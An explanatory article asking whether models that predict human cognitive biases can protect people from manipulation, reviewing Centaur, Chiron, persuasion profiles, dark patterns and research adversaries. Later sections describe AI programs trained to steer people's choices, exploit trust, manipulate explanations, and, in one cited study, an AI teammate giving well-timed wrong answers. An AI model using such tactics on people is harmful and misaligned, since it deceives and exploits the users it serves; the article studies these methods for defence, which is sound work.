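# Can models that predict human cognitive biases protect people from manipulation?

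## Background: biases, nudges, boosts and manipulation

Cognitive biases are mistakes that people make in a regular, predictable way. Models fitted to records of human behaviour now predict these mistakes for whole populations and sometimes for a single person. Sellers and political campaigns can use the predictions to exploit people's mistakes. In principle, a protective tool can use the same predictions to warn a person who is about to make one.

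For example, a traveller looking at a hotel room online might see a clock counting down from ten minutes beside the words "only 1 left". Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020) observe in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of psychological tools for internet users, that booking sites and airlines often use urgency and scarcity in this way. Suppose a model fitted to the site's records of the traveller's earlier visits predicts that she hurries when stock looks scarce. The site can use this prediction to show her the clock whenever she hesitates. A browser extension can use the same prediction to pause the page and point out that the clock goes back to ten minutes each time she reloads it. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), a paper on automatic detection, describes a real clock of this kind on a site that offered new members half price for six minutes, and then another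 six minutes to anyone who came back.

The extension's task is harder than the site's. The site loses little when its prediction is wrong, since a traveller who doesn't hurry will probably ignore the clock. The extension has to predict the traveller's reaction correctly and also judge whether the clock is honest. Some clocks are, and a user who gets several mistaken warnings may well switch the extension off.

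### Cognitive biases and the models that predict them

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard. The errors lean in one direction, so someone who guesses room prices too high one day and too low the next is inaccurate but not biased. Calling a judgement biased requires naming the standard, such as the rules of probability or the choice the person would make with full information.

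Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on a first number. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a wheel of fortune. People watched the wheel stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage themselves. The number was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust away from the starting number but stop too soon.

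In a shop, the starting number may be a crossed-out price. In *Urgency claims and price reduction claims*, an open letter to online businesses from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, Dinmore (2023) gives the example of a trader who advertises a reduction from £150 to £100 after selling five items at the higher price and 200 at the lower.

The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever option is already in place. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, describes a phone-accessory shop that used pre-ticked boxes to add products such as a USB charger to the customer's order. A pre-ticked box should not change whether a customer wants a charger. Suppose 10 of 100 customers tick an empty box, while 60 of another 100 similar customers leave a ticked box alone. The default then accounts for the 50 extra purchases.

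That difference is already a crude *bias model*, meaning any model fitted to human behaviour that predicts where people's judgements or choices will depart from a standard. A finer model would predict which customers leave the box ticked. Storing such an estimate for one person creates a *bias profile*, which is a record of that person's biases or of traits thought to make them easier to influence.

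Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, explain how to build something very close to this, which they call a persuasion profile. It holds an estimate, for each user, of how well different kinds of appeal work, scarcity among them. Say a system has shown one person a message *n* times and it has worked *k* times. The plain success rate *k/n* is unreliable when *n* is small, so the system mixes in what it knows about everybody else:

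estimate = (*k* + *Mμ*) / (*n* + *M*)

Here *μ* is the message's success rate across all users, and *M* sets how much weight that rate gets. Kaptein and van Halteren give the example of a message that works 70% of the time in general but 30% of the time on one visitor. If the 30% comes from ten attempts and *M* is 10, the estimate is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50%. After a hundred attempts at the same rate, the estimate falls to about 34%, close to the visitor's own rate. Whoever interacts with a person most often therefore tends to have the best profile of them, and that is more likely to be a large platform than a protective tool. According to *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, a designer can also build a profile from standard questionnaires.

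Some researchers regard many so-called biases as sensible shortcuts in the right environments. Tversky and Kahneman themselves call the underlying rules of thumb "quite useful" in general. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, go further and argue that simple rules can match or beat more complex methods when information is incomplete, as it usually is outside the laboratory. Using scarcity to judge a product is one example of such a shortcut. A product may be almost out of stock because many earlier customers judged it worth buying, as Kaptein and van Halteren point out, and the chance to buy it may not soon return. A tool that taught the traveller to ignore every low-stock message would make her miss some rooms she wanted.

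### Nudges, boosts and inoculation

A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that steers behaviour while leaving every option open. The standard example, from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, is a canteen that puts fruit at eye level. Banning junk food is not a nudge, because it removes an option. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan, with the right to leave, is a nudge that works through the default effect.

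A *boost* builds a person's own skill or knowledge so that they decide better by their own goals. In Herzog and Hertwig's example from medical training, 10% of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis. A particular set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. The boost teaches doctors to work out how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis by turning the percentages into counts of people. Of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show them too. So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms, or 47%, have sepsis. A doctor who has learned this method can also use it for other diseases.

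People may never notice a nudge, whereas a boost needs their attention and cooperation, and they can decline it. Researchers dispute how well either one works. *Self-nudging* combines the two, in that people rearrange their own surroundings, for instance by keeping chocolate out of sight. A traveller nudges herself if she installs an extension that delays every payment button by a minute.

*Inoculation*, or prebunking, means teaching people about a manipulative technique before they encounter it, so that they can recognise and resist it. For example, someone could show the traveller a resetting clock and explain the trick some weeks before she books a holiday. Kozyreva and colleagues class inoculation as a kind of boost.

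### Manipulation, dark patterns and microtargeting

*Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgement, rather than by giving reasons the person can assess. A hotel manipulates a traveller if it runs a meaningless countdown clock beside the price, but not if it truthfully writes "this is our last room for Friday", which gives her a reason to book. Kozyreva and colleagues also separate manipulation from coercion, which removes the alternatives.

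A narrower definition, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), requires online manipulation to be covert and to target a vulnerability in someone's decision-making. This excludes "confirmshaming", the practice of labelling the refusal button with something like "No thanks, I hate saving money", because nothing is hidden, even though the practice works through shame instead of reasons.

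A *dark pattern* is a feature of an interface or conversation that steers users against their own interests. Examples include confirmshaming and subscriptions that take a few clicks to start but a letter to customer service to cancel. Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns on about 11% of the shopping sites they examined, and they regard this as a lower bound because their software analysed only text. Dark patterns often use the same mechanisms as nudges. A pre-ticked box that adds a charger to an order and automatic enrolment in a pension both rely on defaults, but they differ in whose interests the default serves.

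Researchers do not always agree on which bias a dark pattern exploits. Mathur and colleagues attribute the effect of countdown timers to scarcity bias, the tendency to value scarce things more. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of dark patterns aimed at AI agents that browse the web, adds loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The distinction matters more to someone writing a warning than to a seller, who only needs the timer to increase sales. A hotel customer worried about losing a discount may need a different explanation from one who thinks the room must be popular.

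*Microtargeting* is choosing or writing a message to fit the inferred attributes of a person or small group. Kozyreva and colleagues recount a report by a former employee of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica that Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign sent fear-based messages to people who scored high on neuroticism, a personality trait linked to anxiety. Microtargeting can be harmless, as when a bookshop tells readers of crime novels about a new one. It starts to become manipulation when the message covertly exploits an inferred weakness.

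### What a defence has to do

A defence built on bias prediction has to complete five steps.

1. **Predict the person's bias.** The tool needs to know that this traveller hurries when stock looks scarce. An average for all travellers may be enough if nearly everyone behaves alike, and will mislead if they do not.

2. **Detect an attempt to use it.** The evidence is often off the page. To find out which timers were false, Mathur and colleagues had software revisit the sites every four hours for five days, which no traveller with ten minutes on the clock can do. Literal truth does not settle the matter either. Dinmore describes a seller who announces that ten people are looking at a product when ten people really are, but the warehouse is full and there is no need to hurry. In a conversation with a chatbot the detecting may fall to a *monitor*, a second system that reads the exchange and warns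 the user about manipulation.

3. **Tell the person in a usable form.** "You are prone to scarcity bias" is accurate and not much help at the moment of payment. "This clock restarts when you reload the page" gives the traveller something she can check. A tool can also use a *debiasing prompt*, a question or instruction meant to reduce a bias in the next judgement, such as "What would you pay for this room if you had not seen the old price?" People can give such prompts to language models as well.

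4. **Have the person resist.** The traveller still has to take her time, with the clock running in front of her.

5. **Keep the prediction from helping the manipulator.** A file recording that she hurries when stock looks scarce is worth money to every hotel she will ever visit. If the tool's maker sells the file or loses it to a thief, she may end up worse off than if she had never installed the tool.

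If the first four steps of this chain each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, all four succeed only 41% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen because they anchor on the chance of a single one, and designers of protective tools presumably do the same. Research on such tools is also spread unevenly across the steps. Work on predicting choices concerns the first step, while studies of warnings and training mostly concern the middle three, so a good result at one step is little evidence that the others will succeed.

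### Why noticing is not the same as resisting

*Detection* means that a person or a system correctly recognises an attempt at influence. *Resistance* means that the person's belief or choice moves less toward what the influencer wants. Either can happen without the other. The traveller may recognise the clock as a pressure tactic and still book in a hurry because she slightly worries that the room will go. Or she may notice nothing and stay unmoved because she was only comparing prices. The people who watched Tversky and Kahneman's wheel could see exactly where their number came from, but it still influenced their estimates.

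The two also need different measurements. A test of detection has to include honest messages, because otherwise a tool could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Mathur and colleagues found 393 countdown timers and showed that 157 were deceptive. A tool that flagged all 393 would have caught all 157 deceptive ones, but it would also have flagged 236 in which the researchers had found no deception. Some of those 236 warnings would probably have been *false alarms*, meaning warnings about honest or helpful influence.

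Measuring resistance requires comparing groups of people. Suppose 25 of every 100 travellers book when the page has no clock, 40 book when it has one, and 31 book when it has both a clock and a warning. The clock produced 15 extra bookings and the warning prevented 9 of them, so the warning undid 60% of the clock's effect. If only 20 booked when the page had both, the warning would have put off people who would have booked without the clock, some of whom presumably wanted the room. Comparing only the two groups that saw the clock would miss this and make the warning look even better.

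## Centaur and Chiron: how well models predict people's choices

A tool that warns a hotel customer about a countdown clock first has to predict how she will react to it. Centaur and Chiron are two of the broadest attempts so far at this kind of prediction. Each began as a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. Researchers then *fine-tuned* it, which means they continued its training on records of what people chose or said about themselves.

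### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

Centaur predicts what a person will choose next in a psychology experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on Psych-101, their dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

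The team rewrote every session as plain text. For example, the transcript of an experiment about learning categories gives the instructions and then describes the trials in order. In one trial, the participant saw a big white square, pressed R, and learned that R was correct. Centaur was given the whole transcript during training but was scored only on its predictions of the participant's responses. The team kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained a small set of extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

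The main test used people whom Centaur had never seen. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each response they took the probability *p* that the model had given to what the person actually did, and then averaged over all *T* responses:

negative log-likelihood = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*

Lower scores are better. Reversing the logarithm turns a score into a typical probability. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice the person actually made.

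| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Older cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Familiar kind of task, third option added | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic problems | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | no comparison |

Each of the older cognitive models is a formula that psychologists wrote for one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh risky gains and losses. Centaur predicted people's choices better than these models in all but one experiment.

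The other rows show results on tests increasingly unlike the training data. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the underlying task. Another test added a third option to a game where players choose between sources of reward, and Psych-101 had no three-option version of that game. Psych-101 also had no logic problems, and both models predicted people's answers to those poorly, though fine-tuning still helped.

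No model could get near 100%, because people are inconsistent, so a gain from 57% to 64% is larger than it may look. If someone picks the left-hand option 80% of the time and otherwise picks the right, even a model that assigns exactly these probabilities will score 0.50, or 61%. But the comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage, because they were tested on people they had not been fitted to. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit these models to one person and then predict that same person's later choices.

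### Good predictions and strange simulations

Predicting someone's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than behaving like them from start to finish. Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which a player repeatedly picks one of two slot machines. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People switch machines some rounds later. A trivial model that predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, because it sees each real choice before predicting the next. If the same model plays the game alone, it tends to stay with one machine even after the odds swap.

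Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When it played based on its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama without Centaur's fine-tuning predicted less accurately but switched more convincingly. This game compared the models with a simple learning formula rather than real players, so the other two tests are stronger evidence.

One of them, the horizon task, gives people either one or six free choices between two machines. People experiment more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern when it played alone. In the other, a card-sorting test from outside Psych-101, people have to work out a hidden rule that changes from time to time. Centaur made far more errors than people do, and a purpose-built model was better at both predicting and simulating people's behavior.

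Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task alone. It scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and seemed to explore about as much as they did. Average scores can match even when the choices differ, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the two teams' findings on exploration remain hard to reconcile.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues argue more broadly in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. In their tests it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and could respond within a millisecond when prompted to, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). They also argue that predicting behavior successfully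 doesn't explain it. A protective tool doesn't need to explain behavior, but the missing limits are a problem for it because some biases probably come from limited memory and attention. A model without those limits can only copy the errors in its training data.

How much this matters depends on how the model is used. An extension that follows a real traveller through a booking site mainly needs to predict their next choice. Its designer needs simulation to estimate what the traveller would have done without the clock, or to test a warning on artificial users first. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some encouragement for simulation. It had AI agents develop theories from experiments on simulated Centaur participants, checked the theories against ten human experiments, and reports that such theories can carry over to people.

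### What the predictions rest on

Critics also suspect that Centaur ignores the task and relies on patterns in people's earlier answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to press J every time. A model that followed this order would have predicted J throughout, but Centaur kept predicting what people had chosen, and did so better than the older cognitive models in all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices, it still outperformed the older models in two tasks. Each change made Centaur less accurate, however, so it had made some use of the deleted text.

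Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a wider version of this test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and examined eight of them on 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. But replacing what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points" pushed the predictions below chance, even though the layout of the text stayed the same. The shortcut explanation therefore fails for these models at least. Centaur was not one of them, but it was trained on the same data in much the same way.

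Centaur's makers have since tested it on more experiments that it had not been trained on. Its predictions were still better than the original model's, by 0.28 standard deviations on average (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*).

Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters can match their reproduction of Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many. A model that small could run on the traveller's own laptop, so a protective extension would not have to send her browsing history anywhere. The hotel could run such a model just as cheaply, and researchers have built adversaries around far simpler recurrent networks fitted to choices in a single game.

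On unfamiliar experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen outperformed the best model with no behavioural training. A booking page with photographs, reviews and real money is surely further from Psych-101 than another laboratory experiment is.

### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Suppose that 30 of every 100 guests hurry when they see a clock. A model that picks 30 guests at random and predicts that they will hurry gets the overall share exactly right, but on average it is right about only 58% of individual guests. A model that predicts that nobody will hurry is right about 70% of them, even though it puts the overall share at zero.

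*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality questionnaires and other tasks. Centaur came second at matching the spread of a population's answers but eighteenth at predicting individuals. The standard deviation of its answers was 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models, though several of those were much better at predicting individuals.

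Even the best predictions of individual people's answers were not very accurate. Given a person's demographic details, the most accurate model predicted 32% of their answers to questionnaire items. When models were given all the person's other answers to the same questionnaire, the highest accuracy rose to 49%.

Basic facts about a person seem to add little in laboratory tasks too. Binz and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a larger collection covering about 208,000 participants. They added the available information about each participant to the prompt, such as age, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. The effect on prediction was negligible, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

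The same paper reports that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that the gap has grown in newer models. Binz and colleagues suggest that raw models pick up human reasoning errors, which later training replaces with correct answers. The effect is small on average, but reasoning experiments show some of the largest effects. An ordinary chatbot asked to predict the traveller's choices may therefore expect her to be more sensible than she is.

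### Chiron: estimating traits from personal records

The models in that test received facts about a person without any special training in how to use them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model that has had such training. The Peking University team fine-tuned an open Qwen model on three goals at once and released the result in November 2026.

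One goal is to measure psychological constructs, meaning attributes such as extraversion, anxiety or impulse control. Chiron turns a person's essays, posts or questionnaire answers into a long list of numbers, *h*. It subtracts an average list, *μ*, so that what remains is how this person differs from others. It then checks how closely the remainder points in a direction *v* that training has tied to the construct. Leaving out some rescaling, the formula is:

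score = *a* × cos(*h* − *μ*, *v*) + *b*

The numbers *a* and *b* convert the result to the construct's usual scale. Chiron covers 109 constructs this way. Few datasets pair people's writing with test scores, so much of the training data is synthetic, including thousands of first-person stories that another language model wrote and a judge model compared.

Another goal is to predict individual answers, so Ye and colleagues hid some of each person's responses and trained Chiron to fill them in from the rest. The last goal is to reproduce the answers of whole populations. Published experiments usually report averages rather than each participant's answers, so the team created artificial respondents whose averages, spread and treatment effects matched the published figures, and trained Chiron to reproduce those respondents' answers.

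Chiron's trait scores correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.390 on average, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for three frontier models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). The average covers nine constructs from five datasets. For all 109 constructs, the team showed that adding evidence of a trait to a record moves its score in the right direction. This is a useful check on consistency, but it doesn't establish that the scores are accurate for real people.

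Chiron correctly predicted about 50.4% of individuals' hidden answers on average across 29 domains, compared with about 39.3% to 41.8% for the frontier models. Most of these domains are questionnaires, so much of the "behaviour" is people's answers about themselves. In four domains that Chiron had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to 39.1%, and the best comparison model was only two percentage points behind.

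Chiron's results for populations look stronger. Across 15 experiments outside its training data, it got the direction of the effect right 90.5% of the time. Its estimates of effect size were off by 0.224 standard deviations on average, while the frontier models were off by at least 1.254 because their simulated people were too alike. An error of 0.224 is still about the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Chiron also correctly recognised that a treatment had done nothing in 14 comparisons, while the other models did so in between two and five. This ability is useful for choosing which sales tactics deserve a warning, since a model that finds an effect everywhere would lead to far too many warnings.

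Ye and colleagues write that nobody should use Chiron for covert surveillance or unauthorised profiling, and that inferring people's dispositions could enable targeted manipulation. They have also put the model and its data online.

### What a correlation of 0.39 means for one person

A correlation of 0.39 is respectable for research on groups. Its square is about 0.15, so Chiron's scores account for roughly 15% of the variation in how people describe themselves.

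Now suppose that a tool tells a user "you are more anxious than most people" whenever her predicted score is above the median, and "less anxious" when it is below. If the predicted and true scores are jointly normal, meaning that together they form a two-dimensional bell curve, there is an exact formula for how often the label is right:

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

We can see why by picturing each user as a random point on a flat surface, with the predicted score measured along one arrow from the centre and the true score along another. The correlation *r* is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The label is wrong only for points in the two wedges where one score is positive and the other negative, and those wedges take up arccos(*r*)/π of the circle. With *r* = 0.39, the angle is about 67 degrees and the wedges cover 37% of the circle, so the label is right about 63% of the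 time.

Guessing would label 50% of users correctly, and the frontier models' correlations imply 60% to 61%, so Chiron would label only about one or two more users per hundred correctly than those models would. Restricting the tool to extreme cases would reduce errors but still leave many. Of the users whose predicted anxiety is exactly at the 95th percentile, about 76% are above the median, and the other 24% would get a confident message that is false.

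The "true" score here is also just what people say about themselves on a questionnaire. A user who wants to know her score can fill in the questionnaire in a few minutes, without giving anyone access to her private messages.

Labeling errors matter less to an advertiser. If it sends a fear-based message to 100,000 people labeled "more anxious", about 63,000 of them will be above the median in anxiety, compared with 50,000 in a random mailing of the same size. The advertiser doesn't have to justify the message to the 37,000 who were mislabeled. These figures don't show whether matching a message to a predicted trait makes it more persuasive.

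### From a trait to one person's bias

A protective tool that gives personal warnings needs to predict how a tactic will affect a particular person, such as whether a low-stock message will make a traveller book a room she would otherwise have left alone. This is different from predicting that low-stock messages raise bookings on average, or that the traveller is impulsive, which is a trait rather than a bias. The evidence from Centaur and Chiron is mostly about average effects and traits.

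Predicting a bias from an estimated trait loses accuracy both in estimating the trait and in inferring the bias from it. Suppose that impulsiveness correlates at 0.3 with how strongly people react to scarcity, and that a tool estimates impulsiveness as well as Chiron estimates its nine tested constructs, with a correlation of 0.39. If the trait is the only link between the estimate and the reaction, the two correlate at 0.39 × 0.3, or about 0.12. The label "scarcity affects you more than most" would then be right 54% of the time.

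The tool could measure her bias directly instead, but it would need a lot of data. Suppose she visits hotel pages 40 times, and books on 8 of the 20 visits with a clock and 5 of the 20 without one. The clock seems to raise her chance of booking by 15 percentage points, but the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is also about 15 points. Even 40 visits, which few people make in a year, would not show whether she is very sensitive to clocks or not sensitive at all.

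Psychologists face the same difficulty in the laboratory. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reviewed the available tests and found reliable ones for about a dozen biases, with weak or missing tests for others. *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) measured 25 biases in the same people twice, three years apart. People's rankings were moderately stable, and much more stable after correcting for measurement error. This suggests that lasting differences in bias exist and that a single test measures them poorly.

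Poor measurement makes the labels in feedback unreliable. If two sittings of the same bias test correlate at 0.5, a third of people will switch between "above the median" and "below" even if nothing about them has changed. Averaging four such tests on each occasion would raise the correlation to 0.8 and cut the share who switch to about a fifth. Better feedback therefore requires more testing of each person, which also creates a more accurate bias profile that somebody else could misuse.

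Oh and Gobet note that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same individual from one experiment to another. More data of this kind won't show how well one of a person's biases predicts another. For example, a model trained on these datasets cannot learn whether someone who gives in to a countdown clock is also likely to overpay after seeing a crossed-out price.

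## An adversary trained on a model of human choice, and the audit built from the same model

A seller who wants to steer people in one setting needs to know only what they are likely to do next there, not how their biases relate to one another. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built programs that steer people this way in three simple games. They trained a small neural network to predict people's choices, trained a second program to exploit that network, and then let the second program play against people.

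### How the adversary works

The predictor, which Dezfouli and colleagues call the *learner model*, is a *recurrent neural network*. It carries a list of numbers from one round to the next as a summary of what has happened. In each round it receives the person's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is on the screen now. It then updates the summary and produces a probability for each possible next action. Like Centaur, it learns to give high probabilities to what people did, but it is much smaller, with a summary of at most 10 numbers.

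The adversary is a *reinforcement-learning* program, which tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that score well. Its actions are the events the player experiences, such as whether a choice pays out. In the two games where it reacts to the player, its inputs include the learner model's current summary, the model's probabilities for the next choice and the round number. In the simplest game, the adversary scores a point whenever the learner model picks the option the designers want.

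In principle the adversary could train on people, but it would need far too many of them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it for up to 900,000 steps in that game. The learner model stands in for people during training and stays fixed.

When a real person plays, their choices replace the learner model's. The model uses them to update its summary, and the adversary uses the summary to set up the next round.

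### Equal rewards, unequal choices

Dan and Loewenstein designed the simplest game for a research competition and described it in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A player chooses 100 times between two options. In Dezfouli and colleagues' version, the options are squares on a screen, and each choice shows either a smiling face worth one cent or a sad face worth nothing. Before every choice, the adversary decides whether each square would pay. The player sees the result only for the square she picks.

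The adversary has to make people prefer one square, the target. It must also assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 rounds, so it can't always reward the target and never the other square.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 484 people's choices and tested the adversary on 157 others. These people chose the target 70% of the time on average, although both squares held the same number of rewards.

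The adversary achieved this through timing. A reward can influence a player only if she picks that square in the round when the reward is there. The adversary tends to put the target's rewards in rounds when the player will probably pick the target, and the other square's rewards in rounds when she will probably miss them. The number she can expect to find is:

found on target = Σ *aₜpₜ*

found on other square = Σ *bₜ*(1 − *pₜ*)

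Here *pₜ* is the probability that she picks the target in round *t*. The value of *aₜ* is 1 if the target holds a reward in that round and 0 if it doesn't, and *bₜ* is defined the same way for the other square. Across all rounds, *aₜ* and *bₜ* each add up to 25.

A player who chose at random would find 12.5 rewards on each square. Suppose instead that *p* averages 0.8 in the rounds when the target holds a reward and 0.9 in the rounds when the other square does. The player will find about 20 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other's. If she picks the target 70 times, it will seem to give a reward 29% of the time and the other square 8%. Her preference for the target is reasonable given these results, but the adversary has controlled them.

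Simulated games show some of the adversary's tactics. In one game, it began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the learner model had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on trials when the model would not choose that square. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards without weakening the preference much. When the model switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back.

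Another simulated player tended to alternate. After trying the other square and finding nothing, it usually went back to the target in the next round. The adversary learned to place a reward on the other square in that round.

### How much the attack depends on the model

These tactics work only if the learner model accurately describes the player. Dezfouli and colleagues checked this with a second kind of simulated player, a *Q-learner*, which uses a standard formula to update its estimate of each option's value after each result. They trained one adversary against Q-learners and another against the model of human choice, then tested each against the other's kind of player.

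| Adversary trained against | Target choices by model of Q-learners | Target choices by model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Model of Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage over the neutral 50% when it faced the wrong kind of player. Dan and Loewenstein had found something similar in simulations with Q-learners. A simple schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last produced 55% target choices. Schedules optimised for the wrong model did slightly worse, at 52% to 53%.

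Real people were also harder to steer than the model of them (70% compared with 76.4%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the training data. They also warn that an adversary can push a game into situations the training data never covered, where the learner model may predict poorly.

But an attacker doesn't need a fitted model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an algorithm entered in Dan and Loewenstein's competition and based on the hunch that people like regularity. The algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on, and stopped the pattern whenever the player strayed. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, the highest figure in the competition.

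By contrast, the competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape choices. The two claims may concern different parts of the contest, since some entries fixed all their rewards in advance while the pattern algorithm reacted to each choice. Either way, keeping accurate behavioural models from people who would misuse them would not stop this kind of steering.

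Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also measured how much money the steering cost players. Players found about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who split their choices most evenly found 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The difference is only about three cents, but it is 12% of the first group's earnings.

### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also used a game that tests self-control. Players press the space bar when they see a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare symbol appears in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary could choose only which rounds those were, and had no information about how the player was doing.

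With the symbols in random order, players made 9.5 errors on average. The 139 people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7, or 23% more. The adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out. A cluster would probably have put players on their guard. A remote server would have been too slow, so the program ran in each player's web browser, which shows that an attack of this kind needs very little computing power.

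In the remaining game, a trust game, a human investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and chooses how many to give to a trustee. The experimenters triple the amount given, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 232 people whose trustee chose repayments at random. They then trained two adversaries to play the trustee.

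The MAX adversary received a score equal to its own earnings. Against 209 human investors, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once they trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

FAIR was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. An investor who hands over *x* units keeps 20 − *x*, and the trustee receives 3*x*. The share that the trustee must return to make the round even is:

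*r* = 2/3 − 10/(3*x*)

To equalize earnings, the trustee should return a third of the tripled sum if the investor hands over 10 units, leaving both with 20, and half if she hands over all 20, leaving both with 30. If she hands over less than 5, no repayment can equalize that round, because she has already kept more than the trustee receives. FAIR therefore also began with generous repayments, which encouraged people to invest more, and only later matched repayments to investments. Across 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either MAX or random repayment.

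MAX and FAIR differ only in the score their designers chose for them. Both start by winning the investor's trust, so she would struggle to tell them apart in the early rounds. FAIR may leave her better off, but she did not choose its goal either. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment in which an AI teammate predicted how far people would trust it and used well-timed wrong answers to lower the scores of three-person quiz teams.

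### Changing the explanation but not the advice

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin tried a similar attack on decisions closer to office work. Some participants read short profiles and judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Others judged whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Everyone saw an AI system's recommendation with an explanation that gave a number for how much each feature of the case, such as age or occupation, had counted for or against the recommendation.

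Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small network to predict them. Its inputs were the case, the recommendation, the explanation, and the product of the case's features and the explanation's numbers. This product represents how an explanation draws attention to particular features. The network predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

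They then used the network to write new explanations. A program started each explanation as random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them to make the desired decision more likely, according to the network. The numbers still had to add up in favour of the AI system's actual recommendation, which the attack never changed. The attack needed no access to the AI system.

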